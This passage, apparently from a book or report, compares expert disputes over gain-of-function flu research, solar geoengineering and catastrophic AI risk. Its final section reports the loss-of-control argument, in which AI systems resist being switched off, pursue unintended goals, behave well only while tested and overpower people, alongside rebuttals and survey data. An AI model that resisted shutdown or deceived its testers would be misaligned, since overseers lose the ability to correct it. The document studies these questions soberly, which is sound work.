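In *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, Lynn Klotz (2015) of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument. Applied to 30 laboratories over ten years, that rate gives a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. Klotz assumed a 10% chance that the infection would become a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did, so the expected toll was 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. But he did not use Fouchier's figures for further spread, and the highest of them would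 reduce the expected toll to about one death. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about what would happen after a worker caught the virus, and the accident reports contain little information about that.

Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, conceded that his factor of ten for extra containment was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird flu viruses, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from stealing a virus. He still thought his critics were presenting apocalyptic scenarios as fact. He was right that a national average is a poor guide to the risk at an unusually careful laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had agreed that an assessment should take such precautions into account. But his figure of 33 billion years rests on round numbers that he had no data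 to support, and is not a credible estimate of the risk.

### What the official assessment settled

The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consulting firm, to make an independent assessment, which it completed in 2016. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports the main figures. Gryphon put the yearly chance that an accident in this kind of American research would cause a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. It judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents. For laboratory outbreaks of natural flu strains, it estimated between 4 million and 80 million deaths.

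Klotz counted 15 laboratories under the funding pause. For that many, Lipsitch and Inglesby's method gives a yearly chance of 0.15% to 1.5%, which is 15 to 75 times higher than Gryphon's range. Fouchier's method gives a chance about 44,000 times lower than the bottom of Gryphon's range. These ratios are approximate because Gryphon considered a different mix of experiments. Still, Gryphon evidently did not find the risk negligible.

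Gryphon's range still spans a factor of 50. Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked for the firm, later called for basic research on biosafety in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017). Without that research, a better calculation would still depend on poor data about how accidents happen. An assessment also couldn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Combining Gryphon's figures gives between 80 and 80,000 expected deaths a year, and the physicist Adrian Kent had thought 120 expected deaths too many for a particle collider. Virologists could answer that flu research, unlike the collider, may also save lives.

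### Would safer research do as well?

Supporters of the research start from the risk of natural pandemics. Fouchier observed that flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the last century, which implies a yearly chance of a little over 3%. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, one laboratory adds between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points to that chance. If a pandemic started by the laboratory would be no worse than a natural one, the research would need to reduce the harm from natural pandemics by between 0.3% and 3% to offset the risk it adds. On Fouchier's estimate of the laboratory risk, almost any reduction would be enough.

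Supporters say the experiments proved that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which some experts had doubted, and identified genetic changes that might warn of a coming pandemic. Flu specialists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding such changes in viruses there, and had also used knowledge of the changes to assess another bird flu, H7N9.

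Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the warnings work. The effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus, and nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the changes that specialists treated as a danger sign, so checking for it could have falsely reassured them. Lipsitch and Inglesby also could not find any effect of the H5N1 experiments on pandemic preparations, because some countries had already been stockpiling vaccines. Even Palese, who signed the virologists' statement, thought the ferret results did not settle whether the virus could spread efficiently in people.

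They also noticed a tension in Fouchier's defence. He argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly in people, which lowers the risk. But if results in ferrets are a poor guide to spread in people, they are also a poor guide to which natural viruses to watch. Fouchier had already argued that the animals could still teach virologists the fundamentals of airborne spread, provided they checked the findings before applying them to people. That argument supports the research as basic science, but not as a way to identify dangerous natural viruses early.

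Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that the research should meet a higher standard. They cited the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of medical research ethics, which permits experiments that endanger life only if the benefits outweigh the risk and safer methods could not provide them. One safer method is to compare seasonal flu strains with other respiratory viruses that have jumped from animals to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby similarly argued that any grant for risky work could instead pay for other work, which might also produce unexpected benefits.

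Fouchier answered that such studies were important and already under way but could not replace his own, according to a news report that Transcend reposted. He may be right about the narrow question of what lets a bird flu virus spread through the air, but virologists also disagree about how badly anyone needs that answer. Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research* reports that Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, thought the work did nothing for vaccines or drugs.

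### A review framework, then Covid-19

The NSABB recommended that funding resume once the government had a system for managing the risks, and the government lifted the pause in December 2017. The new framework, as quoted in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, applied to enhanced versions of pathogens likely to be highly virulent and to spread widely and uncontrollably in people. It excluded viruses found in nature, whatever their pandemic potential. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to make the reviews public, which suggests that they had come to accept case-by-case approval but did not trust reviews they could not examine.

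Their article appeared in January 2020, as Covid-19 began to spread. Some people came to believe that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, perhaps after scientists altered it, while others thought the evidence pointed to wild or farmed animals. The question also became partisan in the United States. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had helped to fund research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, argued in the Senate over whether that work was gain-of-function research. Paul used the phrase broadly and Fauci narrowly, so they could have contradicted each other even if they agreed about every experiment. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* called that year for a more precise definition of the experiments that raise safety concerns.

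Knowing the origin would settle only part of the disagreement. Proof of a laboratory escape would show that an accident can cause a pandemic, and would make Fouchier's estimate of further spread even harder to defend. It would count against gain-of-function research in particular only if scientists had enhanced the virus, because laboratories also collect and grow natural ones. Proof of a natural origin would strengthen the case for studying how animal viruses adapt to people, but laboratory accidents would be just as likely. Experts had already had a similar argument about the 1977 flu epidemic, which some attribute to a laboratory accident. Fouchier replied that precautions were much weaker then and that researchers were also testing flu strains on people.

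Experts still shared some common ground after the pandemic. In 2023 the American Academy of Microbiology brought together scientists with differing views. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023) reported in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* that research on infectious agents is necessary and that the disputed experiments are a very small fraction of biological research, which both sides could also have said in 2014.

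### From review to prohibition

In 2024 the US government combined its rules for enhanced pathogens with older rules for research that people might misuse. The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement policy.

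The replacement, the US Government policy of 20 July 2026, bans federal funding where the earlier rules required review. It applies to any biological agent, including those that affect only animals or plants, and names seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist immunity or treatment, changing which hosts it can infect, and re-creating an extinct one. The ban covers research with a substantial risk of such an outcome if it could also have serious consequences for society, such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or the loss of trade in an important crop. An independent board reviews borderline proposals. Purely computational work is mostly exempt.

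The breadth of the term is now a problem for the people who have to apply it. The policy's opening section describes research that nobody should ever do, but a footnote calls for weighing the possible benefits for medical treatments against the harm. Researchers must make the first judgement about their own work, and those who fail to recognise and report banned research can lose federal funding for up to five years. The Cambridge group had asked for quantitative risk-benefit assessments, but the policy requires an assessment for borderline projects without requiring it to be quantitative.

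Lipsitch had argued for tighter control for more than a decade, yet he thought the policy might turn out either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believed the policy was meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research altogether. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

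One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review board are in place. Huxiu counted 40 suspended projects. About half are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the others are on antibodies.

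## What exactly do experts dispute about solar geoengineering?

Most experts agree that nobody should use solar geoengineering to cool the planet now. They disagree about whether studying it would make the world safer, which depends largely on what governments and companies would do with the results. They argue even about small field tests. Unlike an enhanced flu virus, which is dangerous as soon as someone has made it, such a test would release too little material to change the climate.

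### How particles cool the planet

The method scientists discuss most is spreading fine reflective particles through the stratosphere. A volcanic eruption has already cooled the Earth's surface this way. In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere as sulphur dioxide gas. The gas turned into sulphate particles less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, which reflected some sunlight back to space. The Earth's surface was on average 0.5 °C cooler in the following year.

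In *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize, used the eruption to estimate how much sulphur people would need.

1. Six months after the eruption about 6 million tonnes of the sulphur remained in the stratosphere, and the particles had a cooling effect of 4.5 watts per square metre. Each million tonnes therefore offsets 0.75 watts.
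2. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre. To offset all of it, the stratosphere must hold 4 ÷ 0.75, or 5.3, million tonnes of sulphur at all times.
3. The particles last between one and two years, so someone has to add between 2.7 and 5.3 million tonnes a year. At $25 billion per million tonnes, a price Crutzen took from a 1992 American estimate, that costs roughly $65 billion to $130 billion a year.

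People were already emitting 55 million tonnes of sulphur a year near the ground, but particles there last only about a week, so a much smaller amount would have the same cooling effect higher up, where they last longer. Estimates scaled up from a single eruption are rough, though, and the amount of cooling was still among the major uncertainties in a 2025 briefing by the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, according to the University of Exeter.

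### Physical harms and political ones

Whether solar geoengineering would alter rainfall or deplete ozone is a question of physics and chemistry, while whether it would cause conflict between states or weaken efforts to cut emissions depends on politics. The risk of rapid warming if geoengineering stopped suddenly depends on both the physical science and the politics.

Scientists agree that solar geoengineering would reduce rainfall, because a cooler surface evaporates less water, but they are much less sure where less rain would fall. Lockley (2025), in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (November'2025)*, summarises a study which found that cooling with particles would dry the Asian monsoon no more than the same cooling from emission cuts. Another study in the same newsletter found that the effects on vegetation depend on where the particles are released. Releasing them at low latitudes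 would help the Amazon rainforest, while some other strategies might harm vegetation in the Sahel. Schiff's *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Update* reports that McGraw and Polvani also predicted less rain in the tropics, but warned that models handle the effects on clouds poorly.

Ozone loss is easier to estimate because scientists measured it after Mount Pinatubo erupted, when global ozone fell by about 2.5%. Sulphate particles help destroy ozone by freeing stored chlorine, much as icy clouds do over Antarctica. Crutzen expected that even offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would destroy less ozone than Pinatubo did. The amount of chlorine left over from CFCs is also declining.

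He counted the short life of the particles as an advantage because, if something went wrong, people could stop and the atmosphere would return to its earlier state within a few years. But in June 2026 the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte warned in The Guardian that people would have to keep such a programme running for a century or more to be safe, according to CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026). Both views can be right, because the effect of stopping depends on how long the programme has run. Stopping after two years would undo very little cooling, but stopping after several decades would undo much more, since carbon dioxide would have kept building up while the particles hid its effect.

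If a solar geoengineering programme masking 1 °C of warming stopped, and all of that warming returned within ten years, temperatures would rise at five times the 0.2 °C per decade that Crutzen treated as the tolerable limit. The rebound follows from physics, but it would happen only if governments stopped the flights, and climate models can't predict whether they would keep them going through wars and recessions.

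The fear of conflict starts from the uneven regional effects. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022), in *Solar geoengineering*, point out that the method may be cheap enough for a few countries to use against the wishes of the rest, and that opponents might respond with countermeasures. It may be less cheap than this suggests. Schiff calculated that one recent scheme to cool the Earth by 0.6 °C using existing aircraft would take up essentially all of the world's air cargo capacity during the months of flying.

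Critics fear that energy companies and oil-producing countries would use the prospect of artificial cooling as a reason to delay emission cuts. The evidence is thin. Wieners, Hofbauer, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Solar radiation modification is risky, but so is rejecting it*, cite experiments in which people who learned about the technology became, if anything, more willing to cut emissions. They concede that other researchers contest these results and that the participants may not resemble decision-makers. Merk, Poenitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral hazard behaviour*, found that specialists in the subject would not spend less on cutting emissions than other climate experts would, but these specialists are not the people critics expect to delay.

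### From one essay to rival letters

Before 2006 the idea was on the fringes of climate research, according to SRM360, a website about these methods. Crutzen took it up because sulphate pollution was contributing to more than 500,000 early deaths a year but also offsetting part of the warming from greenhouse gases, so cleaning the air would heat the planet. He called emission cuts "by far the preferred way" to resolve this dilemma and wrote that nobody should use his proposal to justify weak climate policy. He asked for computer studies first, then small tests in the atmosphere if the studies went well. He also noted that nobody had predicted the ozone hole.

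In March 2021 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that the United States set up a research programme, ideally with other countries. The committee also proposed a code of conduct, public consultation, limits on large outdoor experiments and a rule against commercial research. That year a Harvard group had to put off a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous people and environmentalists objected.

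Biermann and colleagues observed that some experts now saw the technology as a possible future climate policy, and feared that growing calls for research would make it seem normal. In January 2022 more than 60 senior climate scientists and governance scholars launched a campaign based on their article, according to Hulme, in *International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*. They asked governments to commit themselves to five things:

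- no public money for developing the technology
- no outdoor experiments
- no patents
- no use of the technology, even if someone else develops it
- no support for it as a policy option in international bodies, including the IPCC's assessments

By April 2026 the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement initiative had signatures from more than 545 academics in 67 countries.

Supporters of research answered twice in early 2023. On 27 February more than 110 physical and biological scientists published the *Letter of support for research on atmospheric aerosols* (Doherty, Rasch, Wood and colleagues, 2023), which favoured studying the technology, including through small field experiments with negligible effects on the environment. The signatories include James Hansen, one of the best-known climate scientists, and Alan Robock, whose 2008 warning made him one of the technology's first prominent critics.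 In March Wieners and colleagues published a "call for balanced research". Four of its seven authors had signed the February letter, so the two documents are not independent. The seven declared that, as researchers in the field, they had an interest in its funding.

In the February letter, Doherty and colleagues opposed using geoengineering now, though the letter is easy to mistake for an endorsement. They wrote that the uncertainties were "presently too large to support implementation", and that an international assessment and a cooperative decision between countries had to come first. Campaigners for a ban also oppose present use.

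### Advisers, start-ups and bans

In December 2024 the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommended a Europe-wide moratorium on using solar geoengineering and negotiations on a global system for future decisions. *Solar radiation modification*, by the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, notes that no adequate system exists and that it is unclear how anyone could create one. The advisers did not rule out research, according to a Guardian article reposted in *Major new European National Academies report on solar geoengineering and climate protection*.

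The Royal Society was more reserved in November 2025. It found that the methods could lower global temperatures if countries coordinated their use, but would only mask warming. In its *Solar radiation modification policy briefing summary*, it took no position on whether more research should go ahead. The British government said that month that it was "not in favor" of using the technology, though it funds research on it.

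Private companies are going ahead while experts still disagree. In November 2025 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, announced a US patent on a balloon that carries sulphur dioxide to high altitude and releases it. The company offered a free licence to anyone releasing less than a ton a year. *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (Chalmin 2026), an update for campaigners against the technology, reports that funding for stratospheric research is also growing fast. Both expert camps object to commercialising the technology. The non-use campaign would refuse patents, and Doherty and colleagues doubted that cooling would ever be suitable to sell as climate credits.

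Some American politicians want to ban the technology for reasons that have little to do with the experts' dispute. The headlines Lockley collected in November 2025 cover a Florida law that had an airport looking for evidence of weather modification, and state lawmakers advancing a ban after complaints about "chemtrails", aircraft trails falsely believed to be secret spraying. By March 2026 some American organisations were resisting such bans, and a United Nations review was examining what the technology might mean for human rights, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026). The state bans would stop the February signatories' field experiments as well as the start-ups.

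### What experts say when asked

The largest survey with published results is Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change* (2019). It covered 723 people from 153 countries, 213 of them IPCC scientists and the rest climate negotiators. New Scientist and the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung both polled climate scientists in the autumn of 2025. Dinneen and Cuff (2025) reported the New Scientist survey in *Climate scientists expect attempts to dim the sun by 2100*. The newest study is Kravitz and colleagues' *Expert Perceptions of the Viability and Importance of Solar Geoengineering* (2026), though its interviews date from 2021.

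| Survey | Who answered | On research | On use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger | 510 negotiators and 213 IPCC scientists | 64% of negotiators and 31% of scientists wanted more investment | 68% of negotiators and 52% of scientists favoured large-scale use in a climate emergency |
| New Scientist, October 2025 | 120 of nearly 800 IPCC contributors invited | Almost half supported small outdoor experiments | 21% would consider it if warming were certain to pass 2 °C; 64% would not |
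| Süddeutsche Zeitung, November 2025 | About 300 climate scientists | 54% favoured research on stratospheric particles | 6% in favour, 80% against |
| Kravitz and colleagues | 63 climate experts in the United States and India | Most wanted more | 3% in favour, 35% against |

The questions differ, so the drop from 52% to 6% among scientists doesn't show that they changed their minds. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger asked about an approaching climate emergency, counted people who "moderately" favoured use as supporters, and left out those who answered "don't know". About a fifth of the 723 are missing from the emergency figure. More of the IPCC scientists favoured using the technology in an emergency than favoured spending more to study it, possibly because the word "emergency" led them to assume that every alternative was worse.

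The New Scientist survey has a different weakness, since only about 15% of those invited replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. It still gives useful information about respondents' concerns. SRM360's *Climate Scientists Expect SRM Deployment Attempt This Century* reports that, when respondents could choose several serious risks, 80% chose unknown consequences, 72% social or political consequences and 68% weaker support for emission cuts. Two thirds expected someone to attempt large-scale use by 2100, and 81% wanted a new treaty. One in ten had avoided contributing to research on the subject to protect their reputation, so the published literature may not represent what climate scientists think.

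Respondents' views in the 2019 study varied with where they expected climate change to do damage. Other things being equal, experts who expected very bad effects in their own country were about 24 percentage points more likely to support research spending, while those who expected very bad effects worldwide were about 18 points less likely to. Support was also lower among people from richer countries and higher among those who trusted governments' climate pledges. Dannenberg reports in *The future of geoengineering* having expected the reverse, that people who had lost hope in emission cuts would turn to geoengineering.

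### Where the two arguments part

The case for research is at its strongest in the 2023 editorial by Wieners and colleagues.

1. Even ambitious emission cuts may not prevent severe harm. Methods for removing carbon dioxide may not grow fast enough, the climate may be more sensitive than expected, and 1.5 °C of warming may already be too much.
2. Models suggest that reflecting sunlight could lower temperatures quickly.
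3. Governments may therefore face a decision about it, under pressure.
4. Ignorance would make that decision worse whichever way it went. If the technology is harmful, a refusal to use it would be hard to sustain without evidence of the harm.
5. Research has risks of its own, but rules on openness, participation and public control can limit them.

Biermann and colleagues reason from institutions.

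1. Artificial cooling would affect every country, and some much more than others.
2. It would be fair only if the most vulnerable countries had real control, including a collective veto.
3. No existing body can provide this. The UN General Assembly cannot bind states, five countries can veto action by the Security Council, and powerful states are unlikely to hand over control.
4. Research makes the technology seem a normal option, creates groups with an interest in it and gives polluters an excuse.
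5. Governments should therefore stop its development now, as they have with biological weapons, without banning ordinary climate research.

The two sides disagree about whether solar geoengineering is needed. Biermann and colleagues think that decarbonisation is feasible and geoengineering unnecessary, but their argument about fairness would still apply if emission cuts fell short. The two sides agree about the politics more than the tone of the debate suggests. Wieners and colleagues want a globally legitimate body to control any use, and accept that a complete framework doesn't exist.

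The two sides disagree about whether research makes reckless or unfair use more likely. Wieners and colleagues think knowledge would restrain governments and might show that the idea is unworkable. They point out that many technologies never get past development, and that stopping research now would leave existing knowledge with a few rich countries. Biermann and colleagues think each study brings use closer. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has yet seen a government decide whether to cool the planet. The growth of private ventures supports the fear that interest groups will form, but it also shows a gap in the proposed ban, which would bind only the countries that sign it.

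Experts broadly agree that solar geoengineering is dangerous. Supporters of research don't deny that it could do serious harm, and most climate scientists oppose using it. Experts have not agreed on how likely a catastrophe is, and the two camps hardly argue about it in numbers. The open dispute is over how to respond to the danger, specifically whether to research the technology rather than whether to use it. This dispute persists because experts also disagree about who could make decisions about the technology. Better monsoon models would not resolve that disagreement, but a treaty that gave vulnerable countries a veto would remove Biermann and colleagues' main objection.

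## How divided are experts about catastrophe from AI?

AI researchers estimate the probability of catastrophe so often that they have a nickname for it, P(doom), whereas the two camps in the geoengineering dispute rarely give a number. Some of the AI researchers' estimates are nearly 100 percentage points apart. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that led to today's AI systems, puts the chance below 1%.

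Most experts fall between the extremes, and many hold views that seem at first to conflict. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must think the risks deserve concern but are generally overstated.

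### The argument for losing control

Someone could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe, for example by designing a biological weapon, and people already suffer from AI-assisted fraud, biased decisions and false information. This section is about Turing's warning that machines could take control even though nobody wanted them to. The argument for it has five steps, and prominent researchers reject each of them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs several of LeCun's objections from a podcast interview.

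1. AI systems will become far more capable than people at almost every task, including AI research. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher, once compared worrying about this to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun expects such systems eventually, but gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.
2. Some of these systems will be agents, which pursue goals over long periods with little supervision. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.
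3. Developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. Training rewards good behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody will trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones.
4. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more by staying switched on, gaining resources and avoiding interference. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. LeCun replies that the urge to survive and dominate comes from evolution, and that machines designed by engineers need not have it.
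5. A system with the wrong goals and superior abilities would defeat attempts to stop it, and people would get no second chance. LeCun argues that other AI systems would defend people, much as spam filters do now, and that advances spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

It is now harder to argue that such systems are too remote to worry about. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. LeCun could still be right that the change will be gradual.

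His point about evolution only partly answers the argument about survival. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it's off. It is still unclear whether real systems will pursue their goals so single-mindedly. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer about earning trust also has a gap, because a system that could tell when people were testing it might behave well only then.

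Differences over each step multiply into much larger differences in the conclusion. Someone who thinks each of the five steps is 90% likely, given the ones before it, arrives at a 59% chance of catastrophe by this route. Someone who gives each step 40% arrives at 1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of nearly 60, though neither considers any step absurd.

Yampolskiy puts the probability of catastrophe at 99% because he thinks permanent control of AI is impossible. He says guaranteeing it would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more while it keeps modifying itself. This is a persuasive argument that control can't be guaranteed, but engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never fall either. Yampolskiy also needs to show that a serious failure will happen and that nobody could recover from it. The probability depends heavily on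 the time period, since a constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century.

Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what the technology can do now and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep pace, and about whether people could recover from a failure. The researchers found the same pattern when they used language models to analyse the 493 episodes of the wider podcast series. Guests drew 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. Forecasts and claims about causes made up only about two fifths of the premises but two thirds of the root disagreements between the two sides, while values made up 11% of those disagreements. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but an earlier project in which opposing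 experts argued for months also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and causes.

Other scholars object to how the subject is discussed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Many of the papers tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. None of the five steps above requires consciousness, so this criticism applies to those papers more than to the argument itself. Bareis and colleagues also complain that the literature contains little about the companies, infrastructure and politics that an uncontrollable AI would depend on. This second criticism is harder to dismiss, because an AI needs computers and electricity, which people might be able to cut off.

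### What the surveys asked

Four surveys give the best picture of opinion beyond the most famous experts. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes that survey's main question about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger survey from June and July 2024. Field's survey was much smaller but asked about the reasons for respondents' views. The fourth, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, which collects experts' judgements in a structured way, usually over several rounds.

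| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this question | 15% | The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk and 11% malicious use |
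| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts, mostly academics | About 10% | Whether they agreed with nine statements | 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| MIT, 2026 | 272 experts on AI, risk and policy | Recruited panel | The chance of catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks by 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |

Experts surveyed in 2023 disagreed about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to produce that mean. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to consequences as serious as extinction.

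AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to differently worded questions. The question with the higher median answer, 10%, covered the same outcome but only if it resulted from people's inability to control AI. This narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Respondents probably weren't calculating very exactly, and when people answer in round numbers, a slight change of mood can double the median.

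Survey results depend even more on who answers. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. Most of the audience had presumably come because the subject already interested them. Researchers who are emailed a survey also decide whether it interests them enough to answer.

With a response rate of 15%, the views of people who didn't respond could completely change the result. Suppose 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction. The share among everyone who received the survey could then be anywhere from about 6%, if no nonrespondents would have done the same, to about 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but the response rate alone doesn't rule them out. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes efforts to reduce nonresponse bias and argues that the survey was stronger than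 most of its kind.

Critics disagree about the direction of bias in surveys of AI researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey leaned towards alarm, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be right, because people who expect powerful AI have more reason for both hope and fear. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely both to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry and to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

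O'Donovan and colleagues also criticised the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and for coming from an organisation focused on existential risk. AI Impacts replied that the response rate to O'Donovan's survey was really 4%. The higher figure of 7.6% appears to count the 7,595 people who started the survey, out of about 99,500 invited, while the 4% appears to count only the 4,260 responses in the final analysis (4.3%).

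Only 3% of the researchers surveyed worried most about existential risk, but a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still think there is a 10% chance of extinction. The survey also counted answers about "alignment and control" (4%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately, so up to about 8% gave an answer close to the argument above. Still, most researchers in 2024 were thinking about other problems, and 87% believed that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

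Field offers the most detailed account of why experts differ. Respondents' answers fell into two patterns. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstate the risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The beliefs in each pattern tend to go together, but many respondents probably held some of both. About half of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, and about a third thought people could always turn off a misbehaving system.

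Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the safety literature. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, which for some contained warnings about AI, and their views barely changed. This is evidence against ignorance as the main explanation, although one short passage is a weak test.

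The MIT figures look far more alarming than the others because the threshold for catastrophe was much lower. A harm could count if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, as a single severe hurricane can, or badly damaged something like privacy or democracy. The 24 risks include false information and inequality as well as dangerous capabilities. If 18 of them each had an independent 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but these answers still aren't comparable with the 5% for extinction. They are better evidence about how much precautions would help. The experts thought that practical, affordable precautions would reduce the harm, but they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of the risks.

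### What the signers agreed to

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 AI scientists signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and so did Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, a leading AI company. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. The statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

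In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement, which Hinton and Bengio also signed. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Adamala and colleagues had similarly put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to make a mirror organism. Scientific agreement would be very hard to reach on AI, because researchers who can't agree on whether the odds of catastrophe are 1% or 99% are unlikely to agree soon that the work is safe.

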